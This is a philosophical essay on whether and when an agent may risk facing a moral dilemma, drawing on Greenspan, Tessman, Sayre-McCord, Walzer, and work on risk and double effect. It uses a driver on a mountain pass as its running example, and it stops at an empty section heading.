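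Greenspan's argument about Sophie does not depend on her feelings. *Subjective Guilt and Responsibility* (Greenspan 1992) defends an account on which guilt feelings can make sense in people who do not believe they are guilty, such as survivors of a disaster or a driver who could not have avoided killing a child. So feeling guilty does not by itself show that someone did wrong. Sophie's case is special because every option is forbidden, as it is for the driver in the skid.

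Greenspan (1994), in *Guilt and Virtue*, adds that a perfectly virtuous person would apparently have to feel guilty after a dilemma. She distinguishes an agent's character from its record of moral action, and holds that feeling guilty and blaming someone else need different justifications. Sophie might therefore be right to feel guilty even if nobody else should be angry with her. So passing through a dilemma can spoil a good record without spoiling a good character. A driver who cares only about remaining a good person has less reason to avoid the pass than one who cares about harming the walkers, but the second driver seems to have better priorities.

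### Requirements that nobody can meet

Most philosophers assume that once an agent has rightly decided to act on one of two conflicting duties, it no longer has any obligation to act on the other. In a reply to critics of her book *Moral Failure*, Tessman (2016) argues that this is true only of negotiable requirements, for which something else can compensate. In her view, a non-negotiable requirement stays in force even when nobody can meet it. She therefore rejects the principle that "ought" implies "can", which Marcus had kept.

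*Moral Failure*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that Tessman identifies non-negotiable requirements using a list of ten capabilities that Nussbaum considers central to human dignity. Violating a requirement is a serious wrong if it pushes someone below an acceptable level of these capabilities. Killing or disabling a walker clearly does this, while blocking a shop door comes nowhere near it.

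Tessman agrees that a moral theory should help people decide what to do in a dilemma. But she distinguishes "what is to be done" from "what it is right to do", and thinks an agent can do the former and still fail morally. In one case from LSE's *Rocks and Hard Places*, a clinician must either kill her patients without their consent or abandon them. Nobody can blame her, but her feeling that she has failed is not misplaced. Tessman would not call this feeling guilt, because she considers blame and guilt "not exactly right" for an unavoidable failure. She describes what she feels in such cases as a pained recognition of having failed. So she and Greenspan both think the best choice can still involve a wrong, but they disagree about how the agent should feel about it.

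Tessman's main evidence comes from love. Bernard Williams imagined a man who could rescue either his wife or a stranger, and who first considered whether morality allowed him to favour his wife. Williams thought this was "one thought too many". Tessman thinks that loving someone makes certain acts, such as abandoning them to die, unthinkable, so a parent who cannot save a child still feels "I must". Testing that feeling against the principle that "ought" implies "can" would require the kind of reasoning that love rules out.

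The reviewer was not persuaded that feeling bound to do something shows that one is. One of Tessman's own examples gives some reason for doubt. In it, a society has to choose between basic health care for everyone and expensive treatment that extends life. Both may seem non-negotiable at first, but once the money has been spent on basic care, people may no longer think that the expensive treatment was required. Whether something feels required seems to depend partly on what is possible. The reviewer also objects that impossible requirements are not demanding, since nobody has to carry them out, "only to feel awful about not doing them".

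This complaint is less convincing when the agent can still avoid the dilemma. At the fork, the driver can meet the requirement not to run over the walkers by taking the detour, and meeting it becomes impossible only once the van skids. On Tessman's view, the driver therefore has a very strong reason to avoid the dilemma, because no benefit can make up for violating a requirement of this kind. That reason is decisive if the van is carrying souvenirs, but it may not be if the van is carrying insulin, because a patient who dies waiting has also lost something that nobody should have to lose. Tessman could then advise the driver to take the better road, but if a walker died, she would not say that the driver had done right.

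A planner may also need to have thoughts that Tessman wants to rule out. The policy "if the van skids, steer left" requires the driver to consider whom to hit. A parent might reasonably refuse to decide in advance which child to save, and might make large sacrifices to avoid ever having to. But it would be odd for the driver to refuse, because the walkers are safer if the driver has thought about the bend.

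### Is it fair to demand the impossible?

Sayre-McCord's argument against genuine dilemmas starts from the moral reaction that calling Sophie a wrongdoer seems to add an injustice to what she has already suffered. We would object to a god who made it impossible for his creatures to keep all his commandments and then damned them for failing, or to a legal system in which every option was a crime. Sayre-McCord thinks that a morality with genuine dilemmas is open to the same objection, because people would be required to do the impossible and condemned for failing.

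He takes any moral theory that allows dilemmas and constructs its "fairer counterpart". Where the original requires an agent to do A and to do B, although it cannot do both, the counterpart requires only that it do A *or* B. In symbols, O(A) & O(B) becomes O(A ∨ B), where O means "the agent ought to". Everything else stays the same. Most believers in dilemmas agree that it is unfair to demand the impossible, so by their own standards the counterpart is the better theory. Sophie may still have a separate duty to take the choice seriously, so the counterpart doesn't necessarily permit her to toss a coin.

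The obvious objection is that a fairer morality may not be the true one. If two people work out what the law is and then design better laws, their designs give them no reason to revise their account of the existing law. Sayre-McCord replies that morality is different, because if we discover that one set of principles is morally better than another, we have some reason to think that the better set contains the actual principles of morality. He admits that the argument fails against a theory whose basic principles strictly entail incompatible duties, because removing the dilemmas might mean giving up the theory's central insight.

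Tessman's theory may well be of this kind, since she could hardly give up non-negotiable requirements that conflict. Moreover, Sayre-McCord mainly objects to condemning people for what they could not avoid, and Tessman doesn't think we should blame them. He acknowledges that his argument weakens as judgments of wrongdoing become less serious.

Tessman also argues that an unfair requirement can still bind. She draws on Anja Karnein's argument about two drowning children and two people who can swim. If one swimmer walks away, the other has to rescue both children. This is unfair to the remaining swimmer, but the unfairness is between the swimmers and does not reduce what either child is owed. The example shows convincingly that an unfair requirement can bind someone who is able to meet it, since the remaining swimmer can rescue both children. It does not settle the point in dispute, which is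 whether a requirement can bind someone who is unable to meet it.

If Sayre-McCord's argument succeeds, an agent that makes an acceptable choice in a dilemma it could not have avoided has done no wrong, and has only the harm and any duty of repair to deal with. The argument is less reassuring for someone who chose to risk the dilemma. The driver with the souvenirs could have met every duty by taking the detour, so it was not unfair to expect the driver to take it. If the skid reduces two duties to a duty to steer one way or the other, that does not excuse the decision to take the pass. On this view, the whole wrong lies in that decision, and how serious it is depends on the harm the driver risked and what they hoped to gain.

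### Evidence from soldiers and clinicians

Psychologists have studied people whose work conflicts with their values. *Moral injury* is lasting distress, often including guilt and shame, after events that violate a person's moral beliefs. A related term, *moral distress*, comes from health care. *Moral Injury in Gaza*, a paper on clinicians, traces it to Andrew Jameton, who wrote in 1984 about the pain of being made to act against one's deeply held values. The paper's example is a nurse who believes in telling patients the truth, but whose hospital supports a family's request to conceal a terminal diagnosis. Unlike Sophie, the nurse believes that there is a right thing to do and that someone is preventing her from doing it.

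Exposure to such events is common. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* cites a survey of 1,232 military veterans, health workers and first responders in which 47.3% reported exposure. *Prevalence of occupational moral injury and post-traumatic embitterment disorder*, a meta-analysis covering several occupations, puts the share of workers exposed to at least one potentially injurious event at 67%. The figures for particular kinds of event were:

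| Kind of event | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Witnessing a transgression by others | 48% |
| Betrayal | 46% |
| Committing a moral transgression | 31% |
| "Perpetration-based" event | 20% |

None of these categories includes only people who had to choose between two wrongs. A doctor who gave the last ventilator to one of two patients and a doctor who falsified a record might both report a transgression of their own. The percentages also measure only how many people experienced such events, not how much worse those people fared than colleagues who did not.

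Questionnaires about symptoms have a similar limitation. *When healers get wounded!*, a study of health workers in Pakistan during the COVID-19 pandemic, used a self-rating scale. The median total was 37, and the middle half of respondents scored between 28 and 47. The item with the highest median, 6, was "I feel guilt over failing to save someone from being seriously injured or dying". A clinician might agree with this after a careless mistake, after choosing to treat someone else, or after losing a patient whom nobody could have saved. Another item, with a median of 5, asked about being troubled by "having acted in ways that violated my own morals or values", and it also doesn't separate people who had an innocent option from people who had none.

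Some researchers have tried to draw the distinction. *The Association of Moral Injury and Healthcare Clinicians' Wellbeing*, a systematic review, describes a potentially injurious event as one in which an ethical dilemma *could* lead to a transgression, and reserves "moral injury" for cases where a transgression occurs. But philosophers disagree about whether a clinician who chose well has transgressed when every option was forbidden. *Complicity in Moral Injury*, a study of health care workers, treats moral dilemmas as a separate phenomenon and argues that participants had mislabelled some of their experiences as moral injury. *Assessing moral injury in health care workers living in secular societies*, by contrast, in its description of the pandemic, groups workers who had to make hard decisions about scarce resources with those who witnessed the results. Research on how choosing between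 wrongs affects people would need to separate these groups.

Moral injury studies cannot show that people who chose in a dilemma did wrong, because these studies define an injurious event by the person's own beliefs. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* says that soldiers and clinicians may feel they have violated their values even when they have kept to the rules of engagement or the medical code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is because moral emotions are largely automatic, so people tend to feel bad whenever they do the kind of thing that is normally forbidden, even if they were justified. We should therefore expect a strong correlation between hard choices and guilt whether the choices were wrong or were right but horrible. Nor would a lack of guilt prove innocence, since some people do wrong without feeling guilty.

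The distress still matters to someone deciding whether to risk a dilemma. *A mixed-methods analysis of moral injury among healthcare workers* lists depression, post-traumatic stress disorder, suicidality and substance use among the problems associated with moral injury. Insofar as choosing between wrongs causes such suffering, this harm to the person choosing is a reason to avoid the dilemma, even if they do nothing wrong.

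## When is a goal worth the risk of a dilemma?

The conflict ahead of an agent may be small or grave, and its goal may be trivial or valuable. The driver's two short routes and two cargoes cover all four combinations:

| Short route | With souvenirs | With insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Busy street, where the driver may have to block a shop door | Go, unless the conflict is very easy to avoid | Go |
| Mountain pass, where the driver may have to choose which walker to hit | Take the detour | Disputed |

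Only the last combination is hard. But the likelihood of the conflict also matters, not just how small the goal is and how grave the conflict would be. Anyone who drives to a gift shop runs a tiny risk of skidding and having to steer towards one pedestrian or another. They risk a grave conflict for a trivial goal, yet almost nobody thinks they should stay at home to avoid it.

### A simple weighing

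One way to include probability is to compare what an agent can expect to lose by going with what it loses by keeping out. As an illustration, suppose that an agent should pass through if

p × (h + r) < v

where:

- p is the chance of meeting the dilemma;
- h is the harm that even the best choice in it does;
- r is the weight of any wrong that remains after the best choice, which is zero for anyone who thinks that the best choice never wrongs anybody;
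- v is the good that the agent loses by keeping out.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a skid on the pass, a skid always kills one of the two walkers, and the detour raises the patient's risk of dying by 30 percentage points. Measured in deaths, h is 1 and v is 0.30, so the driver with the insulin should take the pass if 0.01 × (1 + r) is less than 0.30, which is true when r is below 29. If a hundred drivers faced this choice, about one walker would die if they all took the pass, and about thirty more patients would die if they all took the detour. To prefer the detour, someone would have to think that the wrong done to the walker, on top of the death itself, was at least as bad as 29 deaths.

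The driver with the souvenirs should take the detour whatever r is. If a late delivery to the gift shop is as bad as a 1-in-100,000 chance of a death, which seems generous, then v is 0.00001, and the risk to the walkers alone is a thousand times larger.

In the busy street example, minutes are a better unit. Suppose there is an even chance that the driver will have to block the shop door for five minutes, and a detour would add an hour. If breaking the promise is as bad as r minutes of delay, the driver should take the street when 0.5 × (5 + r) is less than 60. The detour is therefore justified only if breaking the promise is as bad as a delay of almost two hours.

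For the driver with the insulin, the verdict changes with p and r as follows:

| Chance of a skid | The driver should go if r is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 299 |
| 1% | 29 |
| 5% | 5 |
| 10% | 2 |
| 20% | 0.5 |
| 30% or more | (never go) |

Moderate disagreements about r matter less than one might expect. Someone who thinks the best choice leaves no wrong behind and someone who thinks it leaves a wrong as bad as a second death will disagree about whether the goal is worth the risk only if the chance of a skid is between 15% and 30%.

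The driver may not know p precisely. Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that experts who give exact probabilities are sometimes wrong, and that for everyone else the possibility of such an error may be a dominant part of the risk. Suppose a road engineer puts the chance of a skid at 1%, but there is a 10% chance that the engineer is wrong and the true figure is 20%. The driver should then use 2.9% for p, and the limit on r falls from 29 to about 9.

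This weighing is a simple use of expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes as the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty. An agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds these up for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. The entry illustrates this with Frank Jackson's example of Jill, a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She should prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the others would do more good. The driver with the souvenirs should likewise take the detour, even though the pass would turn out to be the better route ninety-nine times in a hundred.

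Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, recommends weighting moral reasons in general by probability. If the certainty of doing some kind of wrong gives an agent a reason of finite weight W against acting, then a probability p of doing it gives a reason of weight p × W.

### Harm that would happen anyway

*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (Woollard 2024) describes a mountain rescue worker who is taking two severely injured men to hospital and notices a third man, Charlie, who is trapped. If the worker had heard about Charlie earlier and taken another road to avoid deciding whether to stop, Charlie would still be trapped. By contrast, the van endangers the walkers on the bend only if the driver takes the pass.

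For this reason, h should include only harm that happens because the agent goes in. Suppose two people are drowning off a beach and a swimmer can reach only one of them. One person dies if the swimmer goes and two die if the swimmer stays away, so going does a harm of minus one death compared with staying away. A swimmer who stayed away to avoid the choice would have to think that failing one person while saving another was worse than a death. An agent that counted every dilemma as a harm, without considering what would happen if it stayed away, would avoid accidents, hospitals and famines, where it might do the most good.

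The insulin patient's need also exists whether or not the driver sets out. If the driver takes the pass and skids, they kill a walker, but if they take the detour and the patient dies, they have only failed to save someone. The sum gives these deaths equal weight, but many philosophers do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains Philippa Foot's view that an agent *does* harm if it starts a harmful sequence of events, or keeps one going that would otherwise have stopped. It merely *allows* harm if it removes something that would have stopped the sequence, or fails to step in. Foot thought that doing harm is usually harder to justify because people's rights against interference are generally stronger than their rights to help.

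The low chance of a skid does not turn doing harm into allowing it. In the entry's example, someone who poisons a person's meals has killed that person even if the poison had a 20% chance of failing.

James Rachels argued that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. He compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with a man who plans to do so, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. The two men seem equally bad. Warren Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how hard an act is to justify. Neither man has any justification, so they can be equally bad even if killing is much harder to justify.

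An example from Frances Kamm supports Quinn. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander could turn it onto another track, where it would kill five others. If killing were as easy to justify as letting die, it would not matter what the bystander did, but clearly the bystander should leave the trolley alone. Similarly, if the pass endangered a walker as much as the detour endangered the patient, the driver should take the detour. This suggests that deaths the driver causes should count for more than deaths the driver fails to prevent, but not how much more.

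In the insulin case, leaving r aside, the driver should go if causing a death is less than 30 times as bad as failing to prevent one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on uncertainty mentions a possible theory on which an agent may kill an innocent person only if doing so saves at least a thousand others. On that theory, the driver could take the pass only if the chance of a skid were below 0.03%.

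Quinn also discusses a train passenger who is on the way to save some drowning people and sees somebody tied to the track ahead. The passenger could stop the train but would then arrive too late. Quinn thinks a passenger who carries on in order to reach the drowning people kills the person on the track, because the train is taking the passenger where they want to go. Many people would say the passenger must stop, even if thirty people will drown. If they apply the sum to the pass, they must also tell the driver to take the detour, since the pass exchanges deaths at the same rate of one to thirty.

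Yet some of them will think the driver may go. To hold both views, they have to deny that a 1% risk of killing somebody is one hundredth as hard to justify as killing somebody. Much of the disagreement about grave conflicts and valuable goals depends on whether it is reasonable to deny this.

### Other routes and other people

The inequality compares the pass with a single detour, but drivers usually have more than two options. Suppose that driving slowly would cut the chance of a skid from 1% to 0.2% and raise the patient's risk of death by half a percentage point. Even if r is zero, slowing down would prevent 0.008 expected deaths among the walkers and add 0.005 among patients. The driver should therefore slow down, although driving at full speed also satisfies the inequality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reports Michael Walzer's argument that agents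 who foresee harming others must be willing to accept some extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm. On this view, the driver should also be prepared to stop and walk ahead to warn the two people, even if the bend is dangerous on foot.

The inequality also leaves out who bears the risk. Quinn argued that if others may injure a person whenever they gain more than the person loses, then that person's body in effect belongs to the community, because the person has no real say over it. This objection is fair, since the inequality gives the same result whether or not the walkers have agreed to the risk. But if everyone could veto any risk to themselves, all traffic would have to stop.

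The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposed a middle course in which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Suppose everyone in the region is equally likely to be walking on the bend and equally likely to need insulin urgently. A rule that let urgent medicine use the pass would then make each of them safer. If shepherds do all the walking and hotel guests receive all the insulin, the rule has the same total effect, but the shepherds bear the risk and get nothing in return. A rule that let souvenirs use the pass would fail Hansson's test in both cases.

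Some philosophers would still object on behalf of the walker who dies. *Contractualists* hold that a moral rule must be one that nobody could reasonably reject, but they disagree about whether to judge it by each person's prospects beforehand or by what happens to each person. When the risks are shared, the rule about medicine improves everybody's prospects. The walker who dies because of it has a complaint if we judge by what happens, but without the rule some patient would have had a similar complaint.

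A walker might also have a complaint even if the van gets safely round the bend. The entry notes that someone who recklessly endangers another person may violate that person's rights or fail to treat them with respect, even if no harm results. The sum counts nothing against the driver in this case. One could treat endangering people as bad in itself, and count it on every trip rather than on one in a hundred. That would give the driver with the souvenirs another reason to take the detour, but it would change the verdict on the insulin only if being endangered were itself nearly as bad as a 30% chance of death.

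### Means and side effects

Many philosophers also think it matters whether a harm is a means to the agent's goal or only a side effect. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, an agent pursuing a good end may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect that it may not cause as a means. A common example compares a pilot who bombs a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die, with one who bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The doctrine also requires the good effects to be proportionate to the bad ones (Moschella, 2023, *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*).

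The computer scientists Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, turn the doctrine into a test for whole plans. They observe that judging each action separately could rule out a step that makes things worse for a while but is necessary for a much better result. In their system, the world consists of facts such as "the man is alive", and each fact and each action has a number for its moral value. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is permissible if it meets five conditions:

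1. No action in the plan is bad in itself.
2. At least one of the agent's goals is good.
3. None of the agent's goals is bad.
4. No harm that remains at the end is a means to a goal.
5. The values of all the facts at the end add up to more than zero.

To check the fourth condition, the system deletes the harmful effect from one or more of the actions that produce it and runs the plan again. If the plan no longer reaches its goal, the harm was a means to that goal.

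Lindner and colleagues apply the test to two versions of the trolley problem. In one, an agent pulls a lever to turn a trolley away from five people and onto a track where it kills one man. If we delete the man's death, the five still survive, so his death is a side effect and the plan passes. In the other version, the agent pushes a big man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body. If we delete his landing dead on the track, the trolley kills the five, so the harm is a means and the plan fails. It also fails the first condition, because the model treats pushing someone as bad in itself. The fifth condition makes no difference, since both plans end with five people alive and one dead.

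On the mountain pass, the harm is a side effect, because the insulin would arrive just as well, or better, if the van missed both walkers. The harm would be a means if the van were sliding towards a cliff and the driver aimed at a walker to stop it. Without the collision, the insulin would go over the edge.

The deletion test has an advantage over ordinary judgment because it is mechanical and classifies the harm in the same way whatever the cargo. Experiments by Joshua Knobe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, show that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. They may therefore be more likely to say that a driver meant to hit the walker if the cargo was souvenirs than if it was insulin.

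But the test doesn't fit the driver's actual decision well, because it contains no probabilities and assumes that a plan leads to one definite final state. The fifth condition is also weak. It requires only that the final state be good on balance, and Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the plan need not be one of the best available. In their trolley example, each survivor adds to the total. If we score the pass in the same way, a plan that was certain to kill one walker would gain value from the other walker's survival. The death and the survival would cancel out, and the small value of delivering the souvenirs would make the total positive. Since driving is not bad in itself and the death is a side effect, the plan would meet all five conditions. To avoid this result, the test would have to compare the plan with its alternatives, as philosophers do when they require agents to look for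 less harmful ways of reaching the same end.

The total can also leave out harms that the agent repairs along the way, because it covers only facts that are true at the end. For example, if the agent breaks a promise and later makes good on it, the total may not count the breach. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a designer who cares about such harms can add facts that stay true once a harm has occurred.

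Even a better version of the test would not settle when to risk a dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation to save a patient's life uses the risk as a means, because the surgeon removes a greater risk by exposing the patient to a smaller one. The surgeon may still operate if the patient agrees. The driver with the souvenirs imposes a risk only as a side effect, but should not take the pass. Consent and proportion, not the distinction between means and side effects, explain these two verdicts. On one Catholic account, proportion depends on how bad and how certain the harm is, which brings the account quite close to the sum.

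### Absolute prohibitions and small chances

Some people think that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the consequences, so no finite value of v could justify it and the sum does not apply. Such prohibitions cannot conflict with one another as long as they cover only what agents do, not what they allow. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* explains that an agent can always obey them by doing nothing, and that an agent compelled to act by an outside force is not acting freely and so breaks no prohibition. On this view, if taking the pass were certain to kill a walker, the driver would have to keep off it, even if the patient was then certain to die.

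It is much less clear what an absolute prohibition requires when the chance of killing is 1%. Huemer considers three possible answers:

- **Any chance of killing is too much.** The driver must then avoid the pass, but also the detour, since any journey by road might kill someone.
- **Only certainty counts.** The driver may then take the pass for a large enough benefit, but so may almost anyone who does almost anything, because almost nothing is certain. The prohibition would hardly ever apply.
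- **The prohibition applies above some threshold.** If the threshold is 2%, the driver may take the pass for a good enough reason.

The threshold seems the most sensible answer, but it leads to a paradox when an agent takes several risks. Suppose three patients each need a separate delivery, and each trip has an independent 1% chance of killing a different walker. Each trip is permissible whether or not the driver makes the others. But the chance that at least one of the three trips kills someone is about 2.97%, which is above the threshold, so making all three is absolutely forbidden. Criminal courts face the same problem on a larger scale. Even if they convict only when extremely confident of guilt, over millions of trials they will almost certainly punish someone innocent.

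Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch therefore proposed applying the threshold to each potential victim separately. The three trips are then permissible, because no walker faces more than a 1% risk. Huemer replies with the case of a soldier who could end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian or by programming a computer to pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. If the threshold is 10% per person, the soldier is forbidden to shoot the man but allowed to destroy a city.

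The same proposal has an odd result on the pass. Suppose the threshold is a 0.7% risk per person. A driver who has decided to steer left in a skid may not go, because the walker on the left faces a 1% risk. But a driver who plans to leave the direction to chance may go, even though the total danger is the same, because each walker then faces only a 0.5% risk.

Another approach gives the prohibition a large but finite weight and caps the total value of everything that might compete with it. Lazar and Lee-Stronach, in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that absolutists can deal with risk in this way, using ordinary expected utility theory. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, and saving lives can never add up to more than 100. No number of rescues could then justify killing someone for certain, but a large enough number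 could justify a risk of up to 10%. If the first few lives saved count as about 1 each, a 1% chance of killing a walker counts as −10, and improving one patient's chances by 30 percentage points counts as only 0.3. The driver would have to take the detour if the insulin were for one patient, but might be allowed over the pass if it were for several dozen.

Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, call infinite weights untenable and say that a ceiling on lesser values seems more promising, because it allows orderly trade-offs between minor ailments and a risk to someone's life. But with a ceiling, when the total is already close to 100, saving another thousand people adds almost nothing, so the agent will refuse to take even a tiny risk to save them.

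Absolutists could also ignore very small chances of violating a duty. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that absolutist theories can then give enough guidance about risk. This would allow ordinary driving, but a 1% chance of killing someone is probably too large to ignore, so the driver would still have to take the detour, even if that harms the patient who needs insulin.

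Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects the assumption behind all these calculations that the wrongness of taking a risk comes from multiplying a probability by a value. He describes a truck driver who could save several days by crossing farmland where children, too short to be seen from the cab, often run about. In his view, the driver must not cross to sell wheat, or even to bring food to famine victims if the children are on holiday and so more likely to be in the fields. But the driver *must* cross with the food during the harvest, when the farms strictly forbid children to play there.

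These verdicts depend on probability, but Tenenbaum explains them by distinguishing the kinds of act to which moral rules apply. Killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different acts, and a higher probability can turn one into another, though at no exact point. In his example, the rules forbid killing, allow endangering a life only for a very significant good, and allow trivial risks for small goods. He also argues that probability alone does not determine whether an act endangers someone. A terrible shot who fires at a man from ten metres away may be less likely to kill him than an ordinary driver who gives him a lift, but only the shooting counts as endangering him.

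On this view, someone can consistently say that the passenger must stop the train and that the driver may take the insulin over the pass, because killing and endangering fall under different rules. The sum lacks this advantage. But the rules in Tenenbaum's example do not explain his verdict on the famine. Food for starving people is surely a very significant good, so the rule about endangering seems to permit the truck to cross the fields even during the holidays. To forbid the crossing, the rule would have to specify how much danger each good can justify, which would make it more like the sum that Tenenbaum rejects.

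Tenenbaum has a persuasive account of repeated risks. He imagines taking a dog to work in a large office where one unidentified colleague has a severe allergy. The colleague would be in danger only if the two of them got stuck in the lift with the dog, which is so unlikely that an occasional ride is acceptable. If he becomes the lift operator and brings the dog every day, the danger is significant, although each ride is as safe as before. He concludes that a series of acts can be impermissible even if each would be permissible alone, and that someone who knows they are starting such a series cannot excuse themselves by considering one act at a time. Similarly, a driver can call a skid on a single trip over the pass a tragic coincidence, but not if they cross it 250 times a year. At a 1% risk per crossing, the chance of at least one skid in a year is about 92%.

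## May an agent accept a role that is sure to bring dilemmas?

Many roles are almost certain to bring a dilemma, but a person accepting one can't know which dilemma it will be. This is true for politicians, army officers and triage doctors, who decide which patients to treat first when there is too little care for all of them. The harm could be anything from a broken promise to many deaths. Similarly, a driver who takes a regular job on the mountain route will almost certainly skid at some point, but can't know when it will happen or who will be on the bend.

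A role also differs from a single journey because other people come to rely on whoever holds it, which makes it harder to back out when the conflict arrives. If one person declines the post, someone else will usually take it and face the dilemmas instead, whereas nobody else was going to drive the souvenirs over the pass.

### Walzer's two politicians

Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, calls this the problem of "dirty hands", after a play by Sartre in which a Communist leader asks whether anyone can govern innocently. Walzer thinks nobody can, and gives two examples.

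In Walzer's first example, a good man is running in an election that he ought to win. To win, he must make a deal with a dishonest ward boss, who wants control over school construction contracts for the next four years. The candidate doesn't even want to discuss it. Walzer does not find this reluctance very interesting if the thought of the ward boss merely makes the candidate feel unclean. But the candidate may have better reasons. Some of his supporters may back him because they think he would never make such a deal. He may suspect that he is tempted for the sake of his career rather than the cause, or fear that deals like this will later prevent him from achieving what he is campaigning for. Or he may simply think the deal is dishonest.

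The second politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war and goes to the colonial capital to negotiate with the rebels. Bombs in apartment buildings around the city will go off within twenty-four hours, and a captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician believes torture is always wrong and has often said so, but he orders his officials to torture the prisoner.

Walzer thinks that both men should go ahead, provided that enough depends on the election, and that both do wrong. He wants the candidate to have scruples about the deal but make it anyway. He thinks the leader has committed a moral crime, and that the leader's willingness to admit his guilt is the only evidence he can give that he is both good enough for politics and not too good for it.

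### Why good people need not stay out

Walzer thinks good people may have good enough reasons to enter politics even if it makes them guilty. He accepts that we probably have a right to avoid positions in which we might have to do terrible things, which he compares to the legal right not to incriminate oneself, but people can give up a right. Some elections are worth winning, and ruthless competitors set the terms on which everyone has to compete, so a reformer who will not use their methods is likely to lose and achieve nothing.

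Walzer thinks a candidate who did not want to get his hands dirty should have stayed at home. By running, he made a commitment to everyone who thinks the election important, and he must now do whatever is needed to win "within rational limits". His time to avoid the dilemma was before he ran, as the driver's was at the fork.

According to *50 Years of Dirty Hands* (Nick and de Wijze, 2023), Walzer holds that a leader who refuses to order torture keeps his hands clean, although he fails the citizens he was supposed to protect. Christina Nick replies that failing them is also a violation, so the leader's hands will be dirty whatever he does. If she is right, declining office is the only way to be sure of avoiding such a choice.

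But the candidate's commitment is less clear than Walzer suggests. Supporters who chose him because he doesn't make corrupt deals have not asked him to win by making one. He cannot be faithful both to them and to supporters who want him to do whatever it takes to win, unless he told them all beforehand what he would refuse to do.

### Was the act justified, or simply wrong?

Many philosophers deny that an act can be both right and wrong in the way Walzer describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* cites Kai Nielsen, who argued that an agent facing two evils should always choose the lesser, and may then feel guilty without being guilty. Absolutists instead hold that torture is wrong however much harm the bombs would do, so the leader in the second example should have refused.

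Either view would be some comfort to a person thinking of running for office, because both leave politicians a way to act without doing wrong. But an absolutist who takes office may decline to do part of the job when people most depend on it, and voters have an interest in knowing this in advance.

The entry also suggests that politicians need dirty hands less often than people say. A party leader who gives a ministry to a competent coalition partner instead of a better-qualified colleague disappoints the colleague but hardly does anything immoral. At the other extreme, stories about torturing someone to find a hidden bomb may be too artificial to be much use in understanding real politics. The philosopher Henry Shue once allowed that torture might be permissible in extreme circumstances, but he later criticised that admission and dismissed such stories as "dreamland".

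Walzer later wrote that dirty hands are permissible only when the survival of a whole community is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a dramatic change of view, and neither of his original examples would pass the new test. But Nick and de Wijze report that Walzer agreed with an interviewer's suggestion of a lower threshold in peacetime than in war. Most politicians will never have a good reason to dirty their hands on the strict view, though on the looser one some will have had such a reason even before they were elected. Someone entering politics should probably expect many small conflicts and possibly a grave one.

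### Keeping one's own hands clean

A triage doctor's dilemmas may come from an earthquake or an epidemic, but Walzer's politicians face theirs because other people are corrupt or violent. In *Moral Purity and the Lesser Evil* (1983), Thomas Hill discussed this second kind of dilemma and asked whether we should do a lesser evil to stop somebody else from doing a greater one. He observed that the question would never come up if everyone were fully conscientious.

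In *Two views on political lesser evil*, Garcia Gibson (2018) uses Hill's names for two possible answers. *Purism* is the view that we may never do evil, even if it is the lesser evil. *Pragmatism* is the view that doing the lesser evil is always permissible and even required. Hill and McConnell both limit pragmatism. Garcia Gibson accepts that these limits may apply to most of life but argues that they do not apply to politics.

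Purism can appeal to anyone considering a difficult role. Like an absolute prohibition on killing, it covers only what people do, not what they allow, so they can always obey it. Purists could therefore work in triage, at least if the job involved only choosing whom to treat first. But they could not tell a small lie to save someone from a murderer, which makes the view hard to believe.

One argument for purism is that we can be certain of the evil we do but never of the evil we hope to prevent. Garcia Gibson, citing Hill, replies that an agent should weigh the probabilities, and may do a lesser evil that is likely enough to prevent a much worse one. This is reasonable, but people tend to overestimate what they can achieve, especially when they would benefit from trying. Someone who wants to be a minister should therefore distrust their own estimate of how much good they would do in office.

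Another argument is that a greater evil is the responsibility of whoever commits it. The philosopher Alan Gewirth imagined terrorists who will explode a nuclear bomb over a city unless a man called Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thought that Abrams must refuse, and that only the terrorists would then be responsible for the deaths in the city. Garcia Gibson objects that other people's guilt does not generally excuse us. If a driver is about to deliberately run over a man who can't see or hear her coming, a bystander who could easily push him out of the way ought to do so. In the same way, people who refuse a post cannot say that what their replacement does with it is no concern of theirs.

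### George and the weapons laboratory

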